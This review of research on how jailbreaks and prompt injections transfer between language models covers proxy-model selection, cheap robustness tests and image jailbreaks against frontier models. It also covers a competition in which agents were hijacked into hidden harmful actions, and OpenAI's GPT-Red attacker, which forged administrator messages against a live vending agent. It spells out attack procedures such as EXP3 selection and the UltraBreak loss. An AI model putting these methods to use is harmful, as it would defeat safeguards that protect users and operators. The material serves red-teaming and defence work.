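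Attacks lose little effectiveness between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another.

The data mattered more for how often attacks on a model succeeded overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in that rate, though the 95% interval ran from 12% to 70%.

### What is known about closed models

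Nobody seems to have published a test of either explanation on a frontier model. Outsiders can't compute nearest neighbours or a refusal direction without the model's activations. A developer could compute both for its own models without much compute, but outsiders would learn the results only if the developer published them.

The closest substitute is to measure similarity from what models write. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and two models counted as similar if their answers had similar numbers. They could then predict a model's attack success rate from the rates of the models most similar to it.

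For the 79 models with complete data, these predictions were more accurate than using the average of all models. With most types of prompt, they were also more accurate than using the average of the provider's other models. Predictions from harmless prompts were about as accurate as those from a typical category of harmful ones. This supports Angell's finding that similarity on harmless text carries information about safety, and extends it to closed models, although stronger closed models have since replaced those in the sample.

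However, Helm and colleagues predicted overall success rates, not whether a given prompt transfers. The benefit is also greatest when a tester can send very few attacks to the target. The best combined forecast gave the target's own result a weight of only 17% with a single test prompt, but 84% with 50 prompts.

*JailBound* tests individual prompts on closed models. Its prompts from Qwen2.5-14B transferred least to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, moderately to Gemini models, and best to a group that included Qwen3.5-9B, OpenChat and Vicuna. Of those three, only Qwen3.5-9B is related to the source model, and weak defences would explain the results for OpenChat and Vicuna at least as well as similarity would. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

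Commercial services may also screen prompts or replies with a separate classifier. The classifier could then block an attack that pushes the model away from refusal just as it did the proxy. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers partly for this reason. Neither explanation of transfer accounts for these classifiers, so a low transfer rate to a commercial service is weak evidence about the underlying model.

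### Choosing a proxy

A tester choosing an open model as a proxy should probably consider how similar it is to the target and how strongly it is defended before considering its parameter count. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B better than suffixes from Qwen transferred to Llama, even though the Llama model is a third of the size. Size may still matter, since the benefit of imitation in Angell's experiment was greatest for the largest student. But the experiment had only three pairs, from different families, so the effect of the student's size can't be separated from the other differences between the pairs.

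How strong the proxy's defences should be depends on its purpose. A strongly defended proxy is useful for finding prompts that will work on the target, because it filters out weak prompts. But a proxy with stronger defences than the target will resist some attacks that would break the target. A developer who wants to find everything that would break the target therefore needs a proxy whose defences match the target's, or several proxies with different weaknesses.

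Attacks may not transfer even from the obvious first choice, a smaller model in the target's own family, as the failed transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 shows. Helm and colleagues similarly found that borrowing a defence from the model with the most similar answers worked better than borrowing one from a model by the same provider.

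## Smaller relatives and cheaper tests as predictors of robustness

The best published evidence for testing a small relative comes from Google's Gemma 3. Researchers tested known jailbreaks on a smaller Gemma to choose among them, and their choice worked almost as well on the 27-billion-parameter version as one made by testing that model directly. Adversarial suffixes had earlier failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. Other researchers have attacked the target itself using fewer resources, or built a small predictor of its behaviour. Most of these methods forecast which prompts will work or how models rank, which has proved much easier than forecasting the success rate itself.

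### Choosing a jailbreak on a smaller Gemma

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked how much harm someone without expertise could do with jailbreaks that are already public. They collected 70 of them and used bandit algorithms, which look for the best of several options while trying them out. The one they describe in most detail for transfer, EXP3, works like this:

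1. Give all 70 jailbreaks the same probability.
2. For each of 9,036 harmful requests, draw one jailbreak at random, apply it and send the result to a model.
3. When the judge reports a success, raise the probability of that jailbreak, and raise it more if it had rarely been drawn.
4. Freeze the probabilities. For each of 1,239 new requests, draw a jailbreak from them and send the result to the target.

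In the proxy test, the team ran the first three steps on one model and the last on another. The target then receives 1,239 prompts instead of more than 10,000. With Gemma 3 27B as the target, these were the success rates:

| Model used to choose the jailbreaks | ASR on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | about 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 89% |

The two-point gap between the 12B proxy and the direct attack is too small to mean much. With 1,239 requests, each rate has a standard error of about one point, and in a related test EXP3's results typically varied by about three points between repeat runs. The seven-point loss with the 4B proxy is more likely to be real.

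Gemma 3 27B was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. It agreed with about 94% of the reference labels on a validation set. A bias for or against its own replies would affect every row of the table, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### How much of the 87% did the proxy earn?

A high success rate is impressive only if the tester couldn't have reached it without the proxy. The requests succeeded 44% of the time with no jailbreak, averaged over the study's 15 models. Many of the requests use technical language that hides their purpose, and models answered those more often. The best single jailbreak, applied to every request, succeeded 73% of the time. Choosing a jailbreak at random did about 27 points worse than EXP3 and hardly better than sending the plain request. Many of the 70 jailbreaks make an answer less likely, and one that encodes the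 request in Morse code averaged only 5%.

Gemma 3 27B is probably an easier target than most, since the direct attack reached 89% on it, while EXP3 averaged somewhere in the seventies across all the models. If it were a typical target, about half of the 87% would need no jailbreak, and all but 14 points would need no more than the best-known one. Its baselines are likely to be higher than the averages, so the proxy probably explains less of the 87% than it would for a typical target.

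Even with full access to each target, EXP3 beat the best single jailbreak by no more than about six points on average, so there was little to gain. A tester who had read that this jailbreak works well might have come close to 87% without running anything on a small model.

The result for Llama 3.3 70B supports the same conclusion. It comes from a different developer than the target and is more than twice the target's size, yet it was as good a proxy as the 12B Gemma. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* links good forecasts to similar representations, but here the proxy evidently didn't need to come from the target's model family. The most likely explanation is that some jailbreaks work on most models, and almost any model can be used to find them.

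That explanation implies that a proxy will fail on an unusual target, and the study included two, OpenAI's gpt-oss models. On gpt-oss-20B, the jailbreak with the best average succeeded only 6% of the time, while another bandit algorithm, exploring on the model itself, found less obvious jailbreaks and reached 49%. A tester who had explored on a Gemma would presumably have chosen the wrong jailbreaks. The two gpt-oss models were also among the best defended, so the proxy would help least with models that are especially hard to attack.

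Shukla and colleagues also used probabilities learned on Llama 3.1 8B to attack Grok, a commercial model from xAI, and succeeded 21% of the time. They didn't explore on Grok directly, so it's unknown how much of the shortfall from 87% came from using a proxy. Input screening may explain some of it, and the success rate on Grok also varied with the settings and the time of day.

### Predicting single prompts

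Choosing a jailbreak is easier than predicting what one prompt will do. Each jailbreak's score averages over many requests, so the quirks of individual prompts largely cancel out. A wrong choice also matters little when several jailbreaks are nearly as good as the best, and 16 of the 70 averaged at least 60%.

Chang and colleagues measured prediction prompt by prompt. Besides their one-billion-parameter models, they trained versions with 150 and 300 million parameters and compared all three with a one-billion-parameter model released by the Allen Institute for AI:

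| Size of the proxy | Average rate of non-refusal | Correlation with the released 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78% | 0.32 |
| 300 million | 70% | 0.44 |
| 1 billion | 49% | 0.67 |

As the proxy gets smaller, both the level and the pattern of its weaknesses match the target's less closely. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between prompts. Part of the fall in correlation comes from the high rates, because a model that refuses almost nothing gives similar results for strong and weak prompts. The correlations also have no confidence intervals. Still, a proxy that almost any prompt can break is of little use for choosing prompts.

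Using several proxy models may help. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) builds safety benchmarks by having a small group of development models generate and select the attack prompts, and reports that using several development models makes the benchmark more effective on other models.

### A proxy attack is not a proxy model

Researchers use "proxy" for two ways of saving compute. A proxy model is attacked in place of the target, while a proxy attack is run on the target itself but needs less compute than the attack it replaces. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A proxy attack can't miss a weakness through differences in safety training between the target and a stand-in, but the tester needs access to the target.

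The strongest correlations in this field come from proxy attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) first built a compute-intensive benchmark from six attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and a set of human-written jailbreak templates. Together, the six methods produced 727 prompts for each harmful request. The attack counted as a success if at least one prompt drew a reply that two separate judges both called harmful. With 300 requests and 33 models, this came to more than seven million attempts.

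They then ran three cheap tests on the same models:

- Direct prompting sends the harmful request as it is and collects one reply.
- Prefilling writes the first words of a compliant reply on the model's behalf and lets the model continue.
- An embedding-space attack uses gradients to adjust the input tokens' embeddings directly, without requiring the result to correspond to any real text.

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics processor, so testing one model on all 300 requests took about six days. Direct prompting and prefilling took about one second per request, or five minutes in total. The embedding-space attack took about five seconds per request.

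The workshop version of Beyer and colleagues' paper reports a linear correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.97 between the results of tests that take little compute and those that take much more. A longer version reports 0.87 and 0.94. In that version, the rank correlation of 0.94 comes from direct prompting, measured across model families, while the other two tests reached 0.79 and 0.90. The linear figure almost certainly comes from a different test, the embedding-space attack, because direct prompting results fit a straight line badly. A tester who runs only direct prompting, the simplest test, therefore gets the high rank correlation but not the high linear correlation.

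### Why a good ranking can give the wrong level

Direct prompting succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models. It rose above that only on models so weak that the full set of attacks succeeded nearly every time. The cheap test thus squeezes models with very different levels of robustness into a narrow band near zero. Four invented models show the effect:

| Model | Direct prompting | All six attacks | Forecast from a straight line |
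|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 20% | 49% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 51% |
| C | 4% | 90% | 56% |
| D | 30% | 99% | 103% |

The cheap test ranks these models in the correct order, so the rank correlation is 1. The linear correlation is only 0.70, and the best-fitting straight line predicts more than twice the actual risk for A, far too little risk for C and an impossible rate for D. A curve would fit better, but the tester would have to run the expensive attacks on many models to learn its shape, and the next model might not lie on it.

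Pal similarly concludes from the jailbreak templates that plain requests understate the absolute risk of every model tested. Pal recommends testing small models both with and without a template, and reporting the success rate obtained with it.

The ranking is also unreliable when success rates are near zero and there are few requests. If direct prompting works on a model 1% of the time, a tester who sends 50 requests has a 61% chance of seeing no success, in which case they can't tell that model from one that never complies. With 300 requests, the chance falls to 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting gave the best ranking only with 50 requests or more, and that the embedding-space attack did better with fewer. They expect the number needed to grow as models become more robust. At a true rate of 0.1%, even 300 requests would produce no success about three times in four.

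Across families, direct prompting had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the full set of attacks, which means it put about 11 of every 12 pairs of models in the right order. Such a test is most likely to reverse pairs with close scores. This partly reconciles the result with the retest by Meade and colleagues, in which a model that refused almost every plain request was easier to break than one that refused slightly fewer. Those two models differed by less than one percentage point on plain requests.

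The figure of seven million attempts overstates the amount of independent evidence, because at least nine of the 33 models appear to be versions of Llama 3 8B that the team fine-tuned itself. Nearly all the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. The six attacks don't include long conversations or prompt injection, so the models may rank differently against a skilled human attacker.

Direct prompting is useful for comparing fine-tuned versions of the same model. The team applied a defence called circuit breakers to Llama 3 8B for between 1 and 300 training steps, and direct prompting ranked the resulting versions by robustness better than the other low-compute tests did. A developer could use it during training to pick a few promising checkpoints, then run the attacks that need more compute only on those.

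Another way to save compute is to run an attack for fewer attempts and extrapolate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested this for an attack that sends thousands of random variations of a prompt. Earlier work had usually fitted the results with a power law with one fixed exponent. On open models of intermediate size, with about 10,000 attempts per prompt, the success rate did not follow such a law. A short run can therefore give a misleading forecast of a long one, even with the same model and attack.

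### Small models as an alarm

A developer can also use transfer defensively, by having a small model help detect attacks written for a large one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, built around models with 125 and 135 million parameters. The small "draft" model writes 20 replies to each incoming prompt, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads each reply along with the prompt. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the replies, the filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. Users never see the drafts, so it doesn't matter that they are badly written.

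The targets had between 14 and 72 billion parameters. With the better of the two draft models, the filter reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, and both passed 98% of harmless prompts. Compared with a classifier that waits for the large model's reply, the filter reduced missed attacks by an average of 17.4%. The filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a reply from Qwen1.5-72B took more than five minutes.

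The results behind these averages differed widely between attacks. Compared with reading only the prompt, the reduction was 57% against GCG suffixes but under 8% against AutoDAN, which disguises requests in readable text. The comparison with the slower classifier had a standard deviation of about 45 points, so the filter must have done worse than that classifier in some set-ups.

The transfer rates vary in the same way. Up to 88% of GCG attacks carried over to the smallest models, while most rates for AutoDAN were below 20%. But the GCG suffixes may not have caused the harmful replies. A GCG prompt contains the harmful request in plain words, and a 125-million-parameter model with no safety training would probably write something harmful in reply to the request alone. Cai and colleagues compared the attacks with ordinary harmless prompts, not with the same harmful requests without a suffix,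 so they can't separate the effect of the suffix from that of the request. AutoDAN's lower rates fit this explanation, because it surrounds the request with confusing text that a tiny model may not follow.

This doesn't matter much when the draft model is used as an alarm. It only has to produce harmful text more often after an attack than after a normal prompt, and a model that never refuses is well suited to that. Its output helps predict whether a prompt is dangerous, but the attack success rate on the draft model doesn't predict the rate on the target. However, the harmless prompts in the test were everyday writing and reasoning tasks. A draft model might raise many more false alarms on innocent questions about poisons or computer security.

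An attacker who knows about the filter could look for prompts that jailbreak the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that finding them with gradients is hard because the two models split text into different tokens, but they didn't try it. An attacker who writes prompts in ordinary language doesn't need gradients and could discard the ones that also jailbreak a copy of the draft model.

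### Half of the model in place of the whole

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for the target chat model by keeping only its first layers and training a simple classifier on top to predict whether the whole model would refuse. This requires the target's weights, but the stand-in shares the target's pretraining and safety training, unlike an independent small model.

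On ordinary safe and unsafe requests, a classifier needed only the first 20% of the layers to reach an F1 score above 0.8 on all five models tested. (F1 combines the share of real refusals that the classifier catches with the share of its predicted refusals that are real, and a perfect score is 1.) When the team ran GCG on the full models and showed the successful prompts to the classifiers, only classifiers that used at least half of the layers were reliably fooled by them. A stand-in that agrees with the target on ordinary requests may therefore still disagree with it on attacks.

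The team also ran GCG on the shortened models and sent the resulting prompts to the full ones. For Llama 2 7B, prompts from the half-model succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% when GCG attacked the full model directly. The half-model's prompts may do better because the search only has to move the classifier from "refuse" to "comply" and, like Yang and colleagues' relaxed version of GCG, doesn't require one exact opening.

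The size of the improvement is uncertain. Any reply that was not a refusal counted as a success. The search on the half-model also lacks GCG's usual protection against suffixes that change the subject, so some of the 70% may be harmless replies about something else. The two rates may also have different denominators. In the test from full model to classifier, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted only prompts that had succeeded on their source. If they calculated the 70% transfer rate the same way, the rate over all requests would be lower.

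Attacking half of the model roughly halves the memory needed, from 40 gigabytes of processor memory to under 20. All five models had nine billion parameters or fewer. If half of the layers were also enough for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the attack would save much more memory, but half of such a model is still large.

### Training a model to say which prompt works better

The remaining approach is to train a small model on the target's past replies. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, took 80 harmful questions, disguised each in 75 ways using one attack method, and sent every prompt to the target 20 times. They then trained Llama 3 8B to look at two prompts for the same question and pick the one with the higher success rate. The team trained it on 60 questions and tested it on the other 20:

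| Target | Which prompt succeeds more often | Which prompt avoids refusal more often |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 91% |
| Qwen | 73% | 79% |

Guessing would score 50%. The team left out pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 points, so the remaining comparisons are the easier ones. Refusals are easier to predict than harmful answers, probably in part because the judge's harmfulness ratings are inconsistent. On new prompts for questions in its training data, the predictor chose correctly 83% to 84% of the time, so some of what it learned was specific to those questions.

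When the team trained a model to estimate success rates directly, its accuracy was only about 60%. They blame the differences between subjects, since the same kind of disguise might work half the time for a question about passwords and almost never for one about suicide. Comparing two prompts for the same question avoids this problem, but a developer can't use those comparisons to learn which subjects are the most dangerous or how often attacks succeed overall.

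A rough ranking can still save an attacker a lot of effort. On one set of questions, choosing the fifth of prompts ranked highest raised the average success rate against GPT-4o mini from 70% to 80%. Trying the prompts in the predicted order cut the expected number of attempts before the first success from 11 to about 2.

Training the predictor, however, required 120,000 replies from each target for the 80 questions, and the result covers only one method of attack. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether it extends to other methods, or whether an eight-billion-parameter predictor works for a much larger target. A developer who can make 120,000 queries could use them to measure the attack's success rate on the target directly.

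## Frontier models as targets: image attacks and OpenAI's GPT-Red

Most of the large targets so far were downloadable models with no more than 72 billion parameters. Testers most want to know about frontier models, the most capable of their time, whose internals only the developers can inspect. Adversarial suffixes from a four-billion-parameter model hardly ever worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers have since tried images instead of text, and OpenAI has trained an attacker against its own large models rather than using a small proxy.

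### Images that work on one model only

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. An encoder turns the picture into numbers that a language model processes along with the words. Attackers can optimise pictures more easily than suffixes because a pixel, unlike a token, can change by a tiny amount, which makes the gradient a much better guide.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against 30 open models, one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but none outside the group.

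The team then tested whether the image transferred between near-copies of a model. On those that started from identical weights and differed only in extra training data, the image raised a score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. When the source was trained for three passes through its data instead of one, the old image raised the score only from 30% to about 40%. So a developer who tests an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) can't assume that the same attacks will work on the finished model.

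Attacking eight close relatives of a target at once produced strong transfer, except to a model that had an additional training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable images, but stress that they don't claim such images are impossible.

### UltraBreak

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to overfitting and introduce UltraBreak, an attack designed to reduce it. They optimise a single image on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-7B for use with any harmful request. At every step the program randomly rotates, moves and rescales the image, so a pattern helps only if it works at many angles, positions and sizes. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discourages fine-grained noise. The finished images contain shapes a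 bit like letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that these transfer because most vision-language models have learned to read text in pictures.

UltraBreak also drops the demand for one exact reply, as Yang and colleagues' relaxed version of GCG did for text. It minimises

loss = average over positions t of [1 − cos(μ_t, m_t)]

where μ_t is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by how probable the model finds each token at position t, and m_t is a mix of the embeddings of the wanted reply's tokens from that position onwards. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The loss therefore falls when the model leans towards any word with a similar meaning.

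On the SafeBench set of requests, an image optimised without the random changes and the pixel penalty succeeded 90% of the time on the source model, but averaged 52% on four other models. The full method scored 82% on the source model and 72% on the others, so choosing the attack with the best score on the source model would have meant choosing the one that worked less well on the other models.

The attack also rewords the request, asking for steps and telling the model to begin with a set phrase. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the image, the team tested the reworded request alone. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

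| Model | Plain request | Reworded, no image | Reworded, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

The image adds less than two points on LLaVA, where the wording accounts for almost all of the effect. It adds between 28 and 62 points on the other three targets, which is real transfer from one small model to others of about the same size.

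The effect is much weaker on commercial models:

| Target | ASR, plain request | ASR, UltraBreak | ASR gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% | 13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% | 14 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% | 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% | 2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The percentages fit a test set of about 50 requests, which would make the rise on GPT-5 a single request. With so few requests, any single gain in the table could be luck, but the gains on the three smaller commercial models together are fairly convincing evidence of some transfer. There is no sign of transfer to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team left the most harmful requests out of its commercial tests, which may explain why the plain requests succeeded so often.

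Two older image attacks also lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 20% and 16%. Perhaps a strange picture next to a borderline request makes that model more likely to refuse, but nobody has tested this.

### Is the gap in size to blame?

Cui and colleagues describe the two frontier models as an order of magnitude larger than the source and consider this gap an inherent obstacle to higher success rates. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a parameter count for these models, so that figure is an estimate.

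Their evidence comes from a smaller experiment, in which they optimised images on Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The attacks generally transferred better when the source model was larger and worse when the target was larger. They expect a bigger source model would let the attack reach bigger targets, but they didn't have the compute to try it at frontier scale.

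That is weak evidence for a claim about GPT-5. There were only two source sizes, apparently with one image each, and another optimisation run could have produced a better or worse image. Frontier models also differ from a small Qwen in safety training and how they process images. Schaeffer and colleagues saw transfer disappear between models of the same size when one had an extra training stage, so size needn't be the cause. The source model's safety training may also matter. Cui and colleagues found that images optimised on LLaVA transferred less well than images from other sources, which they attributed to LLaVA's weak safety training.

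A later experiment also suggests that size is not the full explanation. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimised images on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about as small as UltraBreak's source model. In September and October 2026 they tested the images on two much newer frontier models and reported success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful request into the picture as text, reached 17.3% and 19.7% respectively.

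Their method first finds two images that jailbreak the source, x₁ and x₂, and then a curve of images between them:

image(u) = (1 − u)² x₁ + 2u(1 − u) x_c + u² x₂, for u from 0 to 1

The program adjusts x_c, which bends the curve, until every image along it works on the source. This yields a range of attack images, some of which may transfer better than the two at the ends.

These results support the small proxy less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the plain requests. GPT-5 answered 24% of Cui's requests without an attack, and if GPT-5.6 had done the same here, the gain would be about 18 points, not 42. Zhang's requests include legal, financial and health advice, which Cui's team removed from SafeBench because models may have good reason to answer. Leaving out those three categories lowers the GPT-5.6 average only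 to about 40%.

Besides a small proxy, the method also uses two small classifiers trained on a target's past responses to attack images. One predicts whether the target will answer, the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful, and both steer the search. In a test with open models, removing the first classifier cut transfer to InternVL3.5-8B from 70% to 39%, and removing the second cut it to 55%. Much of the transfer in that test therefore came from information about the target that an 8-billion-parameter proxy could not have supplied.

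### Replaying prompt injections on thirteen models

A public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote the attacks, tested transfer between large models far more thoroughly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final message to the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

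The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model:

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

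Many attacks failed when the organisers retried them on their source models. The repeat success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, so a transfer rate of 44% is not far below what a retry might give.

As with the suffixes from Llama and Qwen, attacks transferred well from the better-defended model to the weaker one but poorly in the other direction. The weaker model here has 235 billion parameters, so small size doesn't explain its poor record as a proxy. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

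The attacks that broke Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, including Qwen. But a person searching for attacks on Qwen has little reason to look for them, because simpler attacks succeed first. A developer could therefore use a weak proxy to confirm most of the dangerous attacks if somebody supplied them, but a search on the proxy will probably stop before finding them.

Attacks that had worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models in the competition, also transferred poorly to Opus, succeeding no more than 10% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on and Opus with it off.

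Part of the asymmetry may come from the scenarios. Only 44 attacks on Opus were available for replay, and participants had broken Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario, so if the 0.5% success rate had been the same in every scenario, participants would have broken it in about four in five. The 13 may be scenarios in which every model is easy to hijack. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so some of the attacks on Opus may have succeeded on other models first.

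Replayed attacks also ranked the models differently from fresh ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the competition, but at 45% it was less vulnerable to the replayed attacks than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). This matters for anyone who uses a fixed set of old attacks as a benchmark.

General ability predicted robustness poorly. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was −0.31. With 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.55 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more robust, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus.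 Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

### How GPT-Red learns

With GPT-Red, OpenAI went to the opposite extreme from a cheap search on a small model. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI presents the project as a way for current models to make future ones safer, and the attacks go straight into the training of new models. A round of training goes roughly like this:

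1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from a company's files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one email or web page, and gives the attacker a goal, for instance to make the defender leak a password.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises.
4. It submits a final version. Automatic checks withhold the reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text outside the permitted place.
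5. The program inserts the final version and lets the defender continue its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack demands. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the original task.
7. Training adjusts both models.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. Early in training, the attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it learned to write text that imitates a defender's private reasoning, which the defender then treated as its own.

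Step 3 gives the attacker access to the real target. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack on GPT-5.1 without testing it, and much better when it could try out drafts on GPT-5.1. An attacker with only a proxy can also revise its drafts, but the feedback comes from the proxy instead of the target.

### Attacks fitted to one defender

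In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed, then found that attacks developed against one defender did not always work on the other eight. This was encouraging for OpenAI because it meant the attacker was probing each model for its particular weaknesses. Earlier attackers, trained against only one defender, had often settled on a narrow class of attacks. But the result is a problem for anyone who can test only a proxy, since attacks that work on the proxy may fail on the target.

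The team also trained attackers against a defender that stayed the same. These attackers did better against that defender and worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse. Wallace and colleagues publish no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. But an attacker trained against a small downloaded model also faces a defender that doesn't learn from its attacks.

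When the attacker and defender both kept learning, later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including those from other stages of training. Skill at attacking can therefore carry over more reliably than individual prompts do. The defender in this experiment was a smaller GPT-5-series model. OpenAI evidently found a small model good enough for working out how to train an attacker, though it then trained GPT-Red itself against its strongest models.

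A proxy with only easy weaknesses might also hide the difference between two attackers. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios. The two progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### Older and newer targets

The team saved attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT-5 models that had not been used in that training, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This fits the pattern from the competition, where attacks found on well-defended models also worked on weaker ones. The result provides little evidence about size, since an older model isn't necessarily a smaller one.

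GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, was much harder to break. In an exercise based on the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts, even though it could query GPT-5.6 as it worked. Replaying the human attacks from the competition produced no genuine successes. However, those attacks were written for older models, and replayed attacks are an easier test for a model than a search for new ones.

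The low rate also depends on which attacks the test includes. The team held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, along with some whole types of task, and used them only for evaluation. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets. A model trained against one attacker may also be less prepared for a different one. GPT-Red was trained less on images and jailbreaks than on text injections, so the 42% that Zhang and colleagues report for image jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 doesn't contradict the rate of under 4%.

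OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users and GPT-6 Luna, a less capable model, for free accounts. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's tests with the GPT-Red method gave these results:

| Model | Resisted direct injections | Resisted indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
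| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% |

Luna's results would have predicted Sol's general level well, and they put the two kinds of attack in the same order as Sol's. They would have predicted Sol's failure rate less well, because Luna failed about one and a half times as often as Sol on indirect injections but roughly twenty times as often on direct ones. When failures are this rare, a few wrongly graded replies could change the second ratio a lot.

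Nobody seems to have published a test of whether attacks found on Luna work on Sol, or whether prompts from a small open model work on either.

### Rehearsing on a simulated vending machine

An AI agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chats with customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation of it to practise on. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

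After testing many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live system and achieved all three. Its message included forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

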